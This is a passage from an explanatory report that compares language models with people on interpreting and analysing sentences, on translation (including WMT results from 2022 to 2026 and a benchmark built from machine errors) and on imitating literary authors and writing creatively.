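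The scoring counts the conventional interpretation as correct, which is debatable. A model that says nobody can tell whether Paul got €50 has made no logical mistake, and people also failed to give the expected answer about the pizza 43% of the time. The question began "Based on what Mary says, is it true that", which sounds like a logic exercise, and models may have treated it as one. Still, a guest who hears about the pizza and isn't sure whether there is any has missed the point. Morosi and colleagues measured how closely models share people's habits of interpretation, which matter more than logic in ordinary conversation.

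Reading literally lowers models' scores here but raises them in the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore any head injury, however trivial. Nearly everyone takes it as a warning not to ignore head injuries, which is almost certainly what a speaker would mean. The answer key follows the literal meaning, so GPT-5 scored 83% on such sentences and people scored 28%. GPT-5's reading would suit an editor checking a contract, but a nurse listening to a worried parent would do better with the human one.

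### Describing how language works

People can speak a language without being able to analyse it, and most never learn to draw the diagrams that linguists use. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023, since revised to cover newer systems) tested models' ability to analyse language with 120 items written for the study, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the responses, and a response counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

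In the first task, models had to draw a tree diagram for each meaning of an ambiguous sentence. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. All four models recognised nearly every sentence as ambiguous, but o1-preview drew correct trees for only 63% of them, and no other model exceeded 33%.

The second task tested recursion, which means placing a phrase inside another of the same type. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1-preview had to diagram the sentence and add another layer. It produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented", which is grammatical, though few people could follow it at normal reading speed. o1-preview scored 87% on the diagrams, and the others scored about 36%. Its lead was larger when the diagrams had to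 show movement, such as the shift of "when" to the front of "When do you think she will arrive?" It scored 93% on those, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored between 20% and 27%.

The last task was to work out a sound rule from 40 words of an invented language. In one language, sounds like f, v and z were doubled between two vowels, as in "affo", "uvvilis" and "pozzija". GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were about as good as o1-preview at identifying which sounds changed, but o1-preview worked out where the change occurs for 63% of the languages, and every other model did so for less than 14%.

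These results show a large advance from one generation of models to the next, but nobody gave the tasks to people, so there is no human score for comparison. Outperforming the average adult at tree diagrams would mean little, because most adults have never learned to draw them. A professional linguist would expect to do better than 63% on the ambiguous sentences.

Linguistics olympiads, competitions for school students, provide a human comparison for a similar skill. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. In Gilbertese, spoken in Kiribati, "Ko nakonako ŋkoe" means "You are walking" and "E nakonako te aiine" means "A woman is walking", so "nakonako" must refer to walking. After several more examples, contestants translate new sentences. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted puzzles of this type from the UK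 competition into a second format, in which the solver matches sentences to shuffled translations. Two high-school students with experience of a North American olympiad solved puzzles in both formats, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the full set. The averages below cover the 16 puzzles that the students worked on.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Converted puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| UK contestants, on average | 49% | Not tested |
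| GPT-5 | 78% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 71% |
| Two experienced students | 92% | 87% |

Both models comfortably beat the average contestant, although some contestants' scores also cover questions the models didn't receive. The models mostly scored below the two experienced students, but two people are too few to establish how good expert solvers are.

The drop on the converted puzzles is harder to interpret. The models may have seen the original puzzles and their solutions, which are on the competition's website, whereas the conversions were new. Models may also be less suited to matching. Their results were erratic. On the hardest puzzles about word structure, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93% to 0%, but on another group of hard puzzles it rose from 72% to 100%. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models beat people on several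 types of puzzle but struggled with multi-step reasoning when memorised answers could not help. Majmudar and colleagues add that people have consistently beaten models at deciphering unfamiliar writing systems.

### Do models make the mistakes people make?

Some of the models' difficulties resemble human ones. When Amouyal and colleagues ranked the seven structures by difficulty, the order for OpenAI's o4-mini correlated at 0.93 with the order for people. Among models of known size, the larger ones generally had orders closer to the human one. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) finds that models, like people, hold on to the first interpretation of a garden-path sentence, but the study had no human participants, so it can't compare the strength of the effect in models and people.

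Amouyal and colleagues found that only models of middling strength show the human pattern of understanding the plain version of a sentence but stumbling on the difficult one. Weak models do badly on both versions, and the strongest do well on both. The effect is also weaker in models than in people. In one common type of garden-path sentence, GPT-2 gives the words that reveal the misreading about a sixteenth of the probability it gives them in an unambiguous sentence. This drop is in the right direction, but *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that neither GPT-2 nor any other model it tested gave those words a low enough probability to account for how much people slow down.

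Models also make some errors that people don't. Leivada and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models decoded sentences with numbers in place of some letters, such as "3e resigned 3is job wi23o92 any warning". People were almost always right, but one model's answer began "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this", a kind of nonsense that no participant produced. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, showing an image before a sentence moved models' acceptability ratings towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings hardly changed, although a preceding passage of text does move them towards the middle.

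### What newer models might change

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4.5 models are among the most recent systems in these comparisons with people, and o1-preview, from 2024, was the best model in both KoGEM and the tests of tree diagrams. Developers have since released much stronger models, which probably no longer do badly on garden paths, since GPT-5 needed only more time to reach between 81% and 94%. It is harder to predict how they would do on conditionals, because models that reason at length did no better on them and following logic more strictly would lower a model's score.

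Retests will need new sentences, because the researchers have published theirs. The retests would also reveal more about linguistic performance if participants could reread the sentences and some participants were editors, lawyers or others who interpret difficult sentences for a living.

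## Do models translate better than professional translators?

At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), at least one machine outscored a professional translation agency by more than chance would explain in nine of 15 language pairs. People were clearly ahead in two others, English into Icelandic and English into Japanese. WMT has tested translation systems every year since 2006, and no other language task has such a long yearly record of human comparison. The record shows models overtaking ordinary agency work in many languages, but it doesn't include the best translators. A newer benchmark also contains thousands of machine errors that a careful person would avoid.

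### How the yearly contest works

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers first gathered recent texts, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. The English set included opinion pieces from February 2025, threads from the social network Mastodon, short YouTube clips with automatic transcripts, and two chapters of an amateur story, with roughly 9,000 to 10,000 words of each. The organisers excluded translations, because translated text has peculiarities that can distort the results.

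Professional agencies translated the texts, and so did 36 teams using their own systems. The organisers added 24 more systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the language models plain instructions without worked examples. There were too many systems for people to judge them all, so the organisers used automatic scores to choose a shortlist.

Annotators compare each remaining translation with the source text, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. In most language pairs they mark the errors and then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100, a method called error span annotation. For a few pairs WMT uses a more detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators also classify each error and the score depends only on the errors. The usual weights deduct five points for a major error, such as leaving out a crucial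 "not", and one point for a minor error, such as a clumsy phrase.

Individual judgments vary a lot. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. If errors of that size were independent, averaging over the 332 English news, literary, speech and social passages in 2025 would reduce them to about 0.9 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because a harsh or lenient annotator affects many passages at once.

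WMT therefore groups systems whose scores don't differ significantly, and calls the top group the winning cluster. It ranks the agency's translation, known as the human reference, like any other entry. A human reference in the winning cluster may be the best entry or only tied with several machines, but if it falls outside the cluster, at least one machine did significantly better.

### The record from 2022 to 2025

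In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked up how the human references ranked in the WMT campaigns that used MQM. The table gives two ranks where the organisers entered two human translations.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Its passages with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
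| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. English to German is the only pair present in all three years, and in 2024 five machine translations ranked above the better of its two human translations. But nine pairs is a small sample. If the five human first places had been distributed among them at random, there would have been about a 1 in 21 chance that none fell in 2024.

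WMT's main results cover more languages and use clusters instead of ranks. By that measure, the human reference was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 pairs in 2024, according to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In 2025 it was there for only 6 of 15. The 2025 report gives the reference's cluster for 13 of the pairs:

| Cluster of the human reference in 2025 | Language pairs |
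|---|---|
| First (winning) | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

WMT changed both the languages and the texts, so the fall from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 doesn't cleanly measure progress. The new languages don't seem to explain the fall, because the human reference was in the winning cluster for three of the four pairs in the table that were new in 2025, but for only three of the nine others.

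The organisers also chose harder texts in 2025. For news, speech and social media, they used a program that predicts how badly machines will translate a document, and kept the documents with the worst predictions. That should have hurt machines more than people, although hard texts are hard for agencies too. The human translators had another advantage in the Czech speech clips because they first corrected the automatic transcripts against the videos. Their translations still finished in the second cluster in both Czech pairs.

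Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine in 14 language pairs, so a user could have picked it in advance. This also makes it unlikely that machines beat the agency only because dozens of them competed and one or another got lucky in each language. The human position has therefore probably declined, though the record can't show by how much.

### How good were the human translations?

A machine can beat the human reference translation because it translates well or because the reference is poor. In 2025, each language pair had a different sponsor and several agencies produced the references. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that quality may have varied between them.

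Some of the human reference translations look poor. The 2023 Chinese-to-English reference finished 12th of 16, with errors in 87% of its passages. It seems more likely that the agency that produced it did a bad job than that 11 systems had surpassed professional translators. According to Kocmi and colleagues' report on 2024, the organisers knew that year's English-to-Hindi reference was below standard.

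Poor reference translations can't explain every defeat. The 2024 English-to-Spanish reference had errors in fewer than a fifth of its passages, the lowest share in the MQM series, and still came eighth. Kim and colleagues warn that MQM scores aren't comparable across years, because the annotators, guidelines and kinds of text differ. But the ranking compares translations of the same texts within one campaign.

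For 2025, the organisers had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, grade the references. The grades don't separate good references from bad ones. The six references in the winning cluster averaged 78.0 and the other seven averaged 77.4. The Russian reference got the lowest grade, 69.7, and human annotators also placed it low, so it may well have been weak. But the Icelandic reference got the second-lowest, 72.9, and human annotators put it 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

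Flawed references do more damage when a formula compares every system's output with them. Kim and colleagues tested this by corrupting good references, for example by replacing the painter Vicente Siso's name with Pablo Picasso's. They scored each machine translation against both the correct reference and the corrupted one. The translation scored higher against the reference with the wrong names in 23% to 98% of cases, depending on which of five formulas they used. When they used such references to rank nine systems, up to 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons reversed.

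Automatic scores can mislead even when the reference translations are sound. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. The comparisons with human translators in this record are stronger evidence than automatic ones because people judged the translations.

The reference translations are ordinary agency work, and WMT doesn't control the translators' time, pay or experience. Beating them is good evidence that a model outperforms typical professionals at translating news and social media posts. A translator admired by other translators, with plenty of time and an editor, might have ranked higher, but no WMT campaign has included one as a separate competitor.

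### Why 2026 doesn't extend the series

The organisers presented the next round, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in Budapest in November 2026, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. "Contrastive" means that an annotator judges several translations of the same text at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. "Dynamic" means that as scores come in, annotators see fewer and fewer translations from the weaker systems, which leaves more time for telling the strong ones apart.

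Both changes should make the ranking of machines more precise. But the organisers also changed the human reference. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs would have no reference, and encouraged the translators of the rest to start from machine output and correct it. According to the description of WMT's companion task on automatic scoring, a program selected or reviewed some of the references.

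A reference made by editing a machine translation can't show whether people translate better than machines. The editor can keep whatever is already good, so the result should be at least as good as the draft unless the editor introduces mistakes. If the edited translation ranked first, it would show that people can still improve a machine's work, which is easier than outperforming the machine from scratch. The series of independent human references therefore ends in 2025, when the best system was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

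Newer models have since translated the 2026 texts, but they were not compared with human translators. *Hy-MT3* gives GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Tencent's own previous system 73.0. Both graders were language models, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also received the top score, 92.6. The scores suggest that systems still differ on these texts, but can't be compared with the 2025 human scores.

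### A benchmark built from failures

Unlike WMT, the Last Translation Benchmark collects only texts that machines get wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), several of whom help to organise WMT, gathered it through a website between May and September 2026. A contributor enters a text and a correct translation. The site shows how up to ten systems translate the text, and the contributor writes rules that any good translation must satisfy. A language model then checks each translation against the rules. The site accepts the example only if the human translation passes and all but two of the ten systems fail. A reviewer fluent in both languages then confirms that an expert translator could reasonably be expected to translate the text correctly.

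The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of them, chosen partly for their difficulty. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third, and Google Translate passed less than 4%. The human translations passed about 99% according to most of the models that checked the rules, and about 90% according to two others.

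These figures can't show that people translate better than models in general, because of how the examples were selected. Suppose a model mistranslates 2% of ordinary passages and a professional mistranslates 3%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a benchmark made up only of passages the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and the professional about 97%, even though the model is the better translator. The Last Translation Benchmark favors people further by rejecting any example on which the human translation fails. A machine would score 100% on a benchmark built from passages that it got right and professionals got wrong.

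Zouhar and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user gets, but it does show that strong models share many weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, which contributors never saw, passed only about 20% of the examples, so the difficulty isn't limited to quirks of the ten systems on the site. On the other hand, contributors made ten attempts on average before they had a valid example. Some of those attempts were probably revisions of the same text, but even people trying to make the models fail often didn't succeed at first.

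### The two new nurses

One of the examples is to translate the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. English "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, "sestra", also means "sister" and refers to a woman. A translator therefore has to work out that the nurses are men, because only men can hold a men's record. Under the contributor's rule, the translation must not use "sestra" or a similar word.

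Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word for "nurses". Gemini wrote "Dvě nové zdravotní sestry", in which the words for "two" and "new" are also feminine, so the phrase describes two women. The sentence is grammatical and reads smoothly. Someone who knew only Czech would be puzzled by the women with a men's record but couldn't tell where the mistake came from. The contributor wrote "Dva noví zdravotníci", with masculine forms throughout.

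The models' mistake resembles the shared errors that a majority vote makes worse. "Sestra" is the right translation of "nurse" in most Czech texts, and the models chose it here even though the rest of the sentence rules it out. They presumably have the necessary facts, since any of them could correctly answer whether women compete for men's records, but they didn't apply those facts when choosing the word.

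The human translation isn't perfect either. "Zdravotníci" gets the sex right, but is closer to "health workers" than to "nurses". It passes because the rule checks only for the error that the contributor had in mind. A sentence about record-breaking nurses is also unusual, but ordinary texts regularly require translators to infer a nurse's, doctor's or teacher's sex from something a few words away.

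### Do readers notice?

The contributors wrote both the human translations and the rules, which gives the human translations an advantage. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people, all fluent in both languages, to score translations of 317 of the examples in 19 language pairs. They scored each translation out of 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Without the rules | With the rules |
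|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human translations came first with and without the rules, which supports the contributors' judgment. But their lead over Gemini was 22.7 points with the rules and only 4.4 without them, even though contributors had picked the texts because machines fail on them.

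The difference has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for WMT. The annotators may have missed errors until they had rules identifying them. If so, WMT's annotators, who have no such rules, probably miss some too, and the contest overrates fluent machines. Or the annotators may have seen the errors but thought them minor until they read the rules, in which case the first scores are closer to what readers care about. Zouhar and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that annotators and contributors disagreed about how much certain problems matter. The first probably applies to some examples as well, because a subtle mistranslation in a fluent sentence is easy to overlook.

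The rules had an even larger effect on the models. When Zouhar and colleagues included them in the request, the models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When models wrote their own rules before translating, the rate rose only to 13%. So the models can usually produce an acceptable translation but don't identify what makes the text difficult.

Some of the jump to 90% is less impressive than it looks, because certain rules contain the answer. One requires "babka" to be translated as a pastry. The result is still useful in practice, because an editor who spots the problem can get a correct translation from a model with one sentence of guidance, but someone who doesn't know the source language can't give that guidance.

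It is less clear how often models make serious errors in everyday use. Tencent's team examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous system and found that 21.2% left something out or added something. *Hy-MT3* reports that the new system cut this share by 74%, which would leave about 5.5%. Language models identified these errors, and no professional translated the same texts, so the rates can't be compared with a human one. Human translators make errors too. In the MQM campaigns, even the cleanest human reference had some kind of error in 19% of its passages. But most people judge a translator by the worst mistakes, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single critical failure may destroy a user's trust.

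### Literary translation

According to Kocmi and colleagues, literary texts were the easiest for machines to translate in 2025, and transcribed speech was the hardest. The test had little to do with what literary translators do, so this result may not contradict the common belief that machines will master literary translation last.

The English literary text was an amateur story from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction website. The Japanese texts were two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because modern readers find the prose easy to follow. The organisers also chose kinds of text that annotators could judge without special expertise. They filtered the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty but had too little literary material to filter, so the literary texts would probably have looked comparatively easy whatever their genre.

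The scoring also gives little weight to the qualities that distinguish a good literary translation. Kim and colleagues note that MQM annotators almost never classify a style problem as major. Under the usual weights, a translation would lose three points for flattening a narrator's voice in three places and five for getting a single fact badly wrong. Those weights are reasonable for a news report, but in a novel the voice may matter more than the fact.

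Annotators also worked on passages of roughly 100 to 160 words. They could see the surrounding document, but a book translator has to keep a character's way of speaking consistent over hundreds of pages and decide early how to handle a pun that returns in the last chapter. Puns remain a problem for models even with help. One rule in the Last Translation Benchmark requires the translation to be a creative pun, but giving a model this rule doesn't supply the pun.

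The 2025 results therefore show that models translate simple stories competently, but provide almost no evidence about how models compare with people who translate novels and poetry for publication.

### Languages with little text

Bhojpuri has some 50 million speakers, mostly in India and Nepal, and Maasai has more than a million in Kenya and Tanzania. Both have little digital text. WMT included translation from English into each of them for the first time in 2025. The human reference seems to have been outside the winning cluster for both, since the six language pairs in which it was inside are all among the 13 in the table above, which doesn't cover Bhojpuri or Maasai.

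If so, at least one machine beat the agency in each, which is surprising for languages so rare in training data. But the ranking is relative. If a hurried or inexperienced translator scored 45 out of 100 and a machine scored 55, the machine would win even though neither translation was fit to publish. Agencies may also struggle to recruit professional translators into Maasai, and WMT may struggle as much to recruit annotators. A win over one reference is therefore weaker evidence for these languages than for German or Spanish, where translators and annotators are plentiful.

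Estonian and Icelandic also have far fewer speakers than German or Spanish, and human translators were in the winning cluster in both, with no machine close to them in Icelandic. So translators have kept their lead in some small languages with well-established translation professions, but the pattern isn't consistent, since they also kept it in Japanese and lost it in Serbian.

Automatic scores suggest that models have improved rapidly in less common languages. *Hy-MT3* tested systems on 64 lower-resource languages. Tencent's previous system scored 67.8 when translating between these languages and English, and its new one scored 92.7, after the team expanded its coverage from 38 languages to 102. GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well on these languages as on more common ones. The table shows its results under two grading methods that use language models to compare a translation with a reference.

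| Languages | First method (TransRubric) | Second method (GEMBA) |
|---|---|---|
| English paired with 31 more common languages | 95.2 | 91.8 |
| English paired with 64 lower-resource languages | 93.8 | 88.1 |
| Mandarin paired with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese | 92.1 | 71.8 |

The methods use different scales, so some difference between the columns is normal, but it grows from about 3 points in the first row to 20 in the last. At least one of the methods must be unreliable for the languages in the last row, and the scores don't show which. Kocmi and colleagues left Bhojpuri and Maasai out of their automatic check of the references because nobody had established that automatic scores work for those languages. The first two rows come from FLORES-200, a test that has been public since 2022, so the models may have trained on it.

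The Last Translation Benchmark doesn't fill the gap, because 31 of its 109 languages have only one example each. In 2026, WMT added Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ligurian and Ladin, but *Hy-MT3* excludes all three from its scores on that year's texts.

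## Do models write better than skilled writers?

Trained writers prefer human prose to a chatbot's by a wide margin, but in one set of experiments they preferred a model's prose after it had trained on a single author's books. The passages were at most 450 words long, imitated someone else's style and followed a supplied summary. The task was therefore closer to literary translation, where the translator is also given the content and has to find the words, than to writing a book. There is much less evidence about original or book-length work. Comparing texts in pairs also doesn't measure how much a model's texts resemble one another.

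### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Almost all the writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programs in creative writing, and several have since won major fellowships or signed with well-known publishers. The writers and models wrote passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

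The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work, and a group of college-educated general readers judged the same pairs. None of the judges knew which passage a person had written. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then repeated the contest with fine-tuned models. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, cut the books into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. For each author, they trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the passages. They excluded the passage used in the contest from the training data.

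*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the majority vote of three experts on each pair of passages. When the models had only the prompt, the majority judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs. When the models had been fine-tuned, the majority judged the model's passage better written in 62.2%. Majority votes can make a preference look stronger than it is, because a two-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. The table shows how often individual readers chose the model's passage. Its figures for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues published.

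| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Odds ratios make these preferences look larger than the choice rates do. Experts judging style chose the fine-tuned models' passages about 74% of the time, or about three times as often as the human ones, but the odds ratio is 8.16. It is that high because it divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74) is about 8.1. On quality, the experts' preference for the fine-tuned models was modest, with a margin of error from 52% to 63%.

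With 131 lay readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no clear preference between people and prompted models, though the readers leaned towards the models on quality. When Chakrabarty and colleagues enlarged the group to 516, readers clearly preferred the models on quality, while style remained a tie. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and preferred the AI's 54% of the time.

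### Why experts and general readers disagreed

General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about passage quality was 0.08 for prompted models and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among experts. The general readers' average therefore combines very different tastes, whereas the experts mostly applied similar standards.

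In their written explanations, lay readers tended to praise text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how much the text left unsaid. One of two passages in the style of Annie Ernaux stated outright that the narrator and her father felt out of place in an expensive restaurant. Two experts marked it down for this and preferred the other passage, in which the narrator watches a girl eat and admits that she didn't know what yogurt was.

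In one example, a fine-tuned model imitated Marilynne Robinson. Its passage opens, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing," while the human passage opens, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." An expert praised the rhythm of the model's passage, and a lay reader called it "very poetic".

The experts' judgments are stronger evidence about whether models write better than skilled writers, because the experts noticed differences that the general readers mostly missed. Publishers may care more about the general readers' judgments, since those readers are closer to the people who buy books.

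### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning removed most of the traits that make chatbot prose recognisable. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages with higher detection scores, but this link largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

Clichés explain part of the experts' dislike. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and experts' choices before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. Cliché density and two other features together accounted for about a quarter, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

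The amount of an author's text used for fine-tuning made little difference to the results. That suggests fine-tuning mainly brought out an ability GPT-4o already had. It replaced the model's default style with the habits of one accomplished writer, which a majority vote over many writers would have discarded. The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author.

The comparison wasn't entirely equal because the fine-tuned models trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts. The writers could, however, choose authors they already knew. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, which the judges compared with three human ones, so the result is based on 30 model passages. OpenAI may also have included some of the original books in GPT-4o's pretraining data, but the models' passages shared little wording with the originals, so direct copying is an unlikely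 explanation.

### Original work and whole books

The judges never compared the models with the acclaimed authors, because readers might have recognised the originals. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat talented early-career writers at imitating Marilynne Robinson, but it does not show whether the model can write as well as she does. Imitation is also an unusual task for a skilled writer. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of a writing tool, notes that writers find it contrived, since they mainly want to develop their own voice and tell their own stories.

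The summaries also specified the characters, the events and often the emotions. Finding a subject worth writing about is much of a writer's work, and neither the people nor the models had to do it. The list of authors included memoirists such as Cheryl Strayed, but the contest didn't require anyone to report facts, interview people or build an argument, as non-fiction writers often do.

A 450-word passage is about 0.5% of a 90,000-word novel. It can show a writer's control of sentences and tone, but not whether the writer can introduce a clue in chapter two and make use of it in chapter thirty. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models they tested could not sustain a long narrative without human help.

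Researchers now generate much longer stories with models, but they have trouble judging them. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compares several methods of generating 20- and 100-page stories. LLM judges scored the stories and marked problems as an editor would, and the researchers found a sample of these judgments generally reasonable. All the methods use models, so the comparison can't show how the stories would fare against a novelist's.

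LLM judges aren't reliable enough to settle the question either. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that their ratings agree well with people's when they rank story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. Human judges are hard to use for books because books take a long time to read. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated model-written books from five sampled passages each, which isn't enough to judge whether an ending works, and their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

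Mirowski and colleagues' tool, also called Fabula, offers one possible way to keep longer stories coherent. Before writing any dialogue, a model plans each scene and decides what every character wants and what stands in the way. To avoid clichés, the model first lists well-known stories that the new one shouldn't resemble. The most elaborate versions generate several candidates at each step, and a model acting as editor chooses which one to keep. These versions produced better stories in the team's own evaluations, but users had to wait much longer for them.

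### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists have tests of creativity that people and models can both take. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with, and computes how similar each of the 45 pairs is. The score is:

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity)

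"Shoes" and "soccer" often appear in similar contexts, so they score lower than "rosemary" and "prickle".

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the more creative half. With its temperature set high, GPT-4 outscored 72% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile.

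The results depend heavily on the method. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) had GPT-4 always pick the most likely next word, and it scored higher than 96% of people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-4 weren't consistently better, and that GPT-4-turbo did markedly worse than the original. Their study predates the models of 2026.

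Naming unrelated words is also a narrow test of creativity, and an even narrower test of writing. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the task mainly measures novelty, and includes a baseline program that picks words at random. A random list can be very diverse without being creative. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also measured how far apart the ideas were in haikus and film synopses, and human texts scored higher than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the human writers were probably skilled, and a good story can use closely related words.

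A more recent review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), similarly concludes that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of this kind of creativity, but the best people remain ahead.

The scores didn't reflect how much GPT-4-turbo repeated itself from one word list to the next. It included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Each list can score well on its own, but a thousand of them contain far fewer ideas than a thousand lists from different people.

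### Measuring sameness

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied the same problem in 1.1 million poems by 16 openly available models. They measured how similar two poems are by dividing the number of distinct content words they share by the number of distinct content words in either. Two haikus about prison, by different models, show how this works:

- "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly"
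- "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream"

The poems share "cold", "walls" and "confine", and have 19 different content words between them, so their similarity is 3/19, or about 0.16. That is also the average for two haikus by the same model on the same topic. Either poem would seem acceptable on its own, but someone who read fifty like them would soon tire of the repetition.

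Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and models in the Ministral family began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes in each model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. The human collection is much smaller, which affects the percentages, and editors had selected its poems. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. They had wide vocabularies, and each could rhyme thousands of different words, but they rarely used most of them.

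Model-written texts also resemble one another in their plots and ideas. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models repeated plot elements across stories but rarely recreated the plots that people had written. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), each additional model-written essay adds less variety to a collection than an additional human-written one, and the gap widens as the collection grows.

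### How post-training narrows the range

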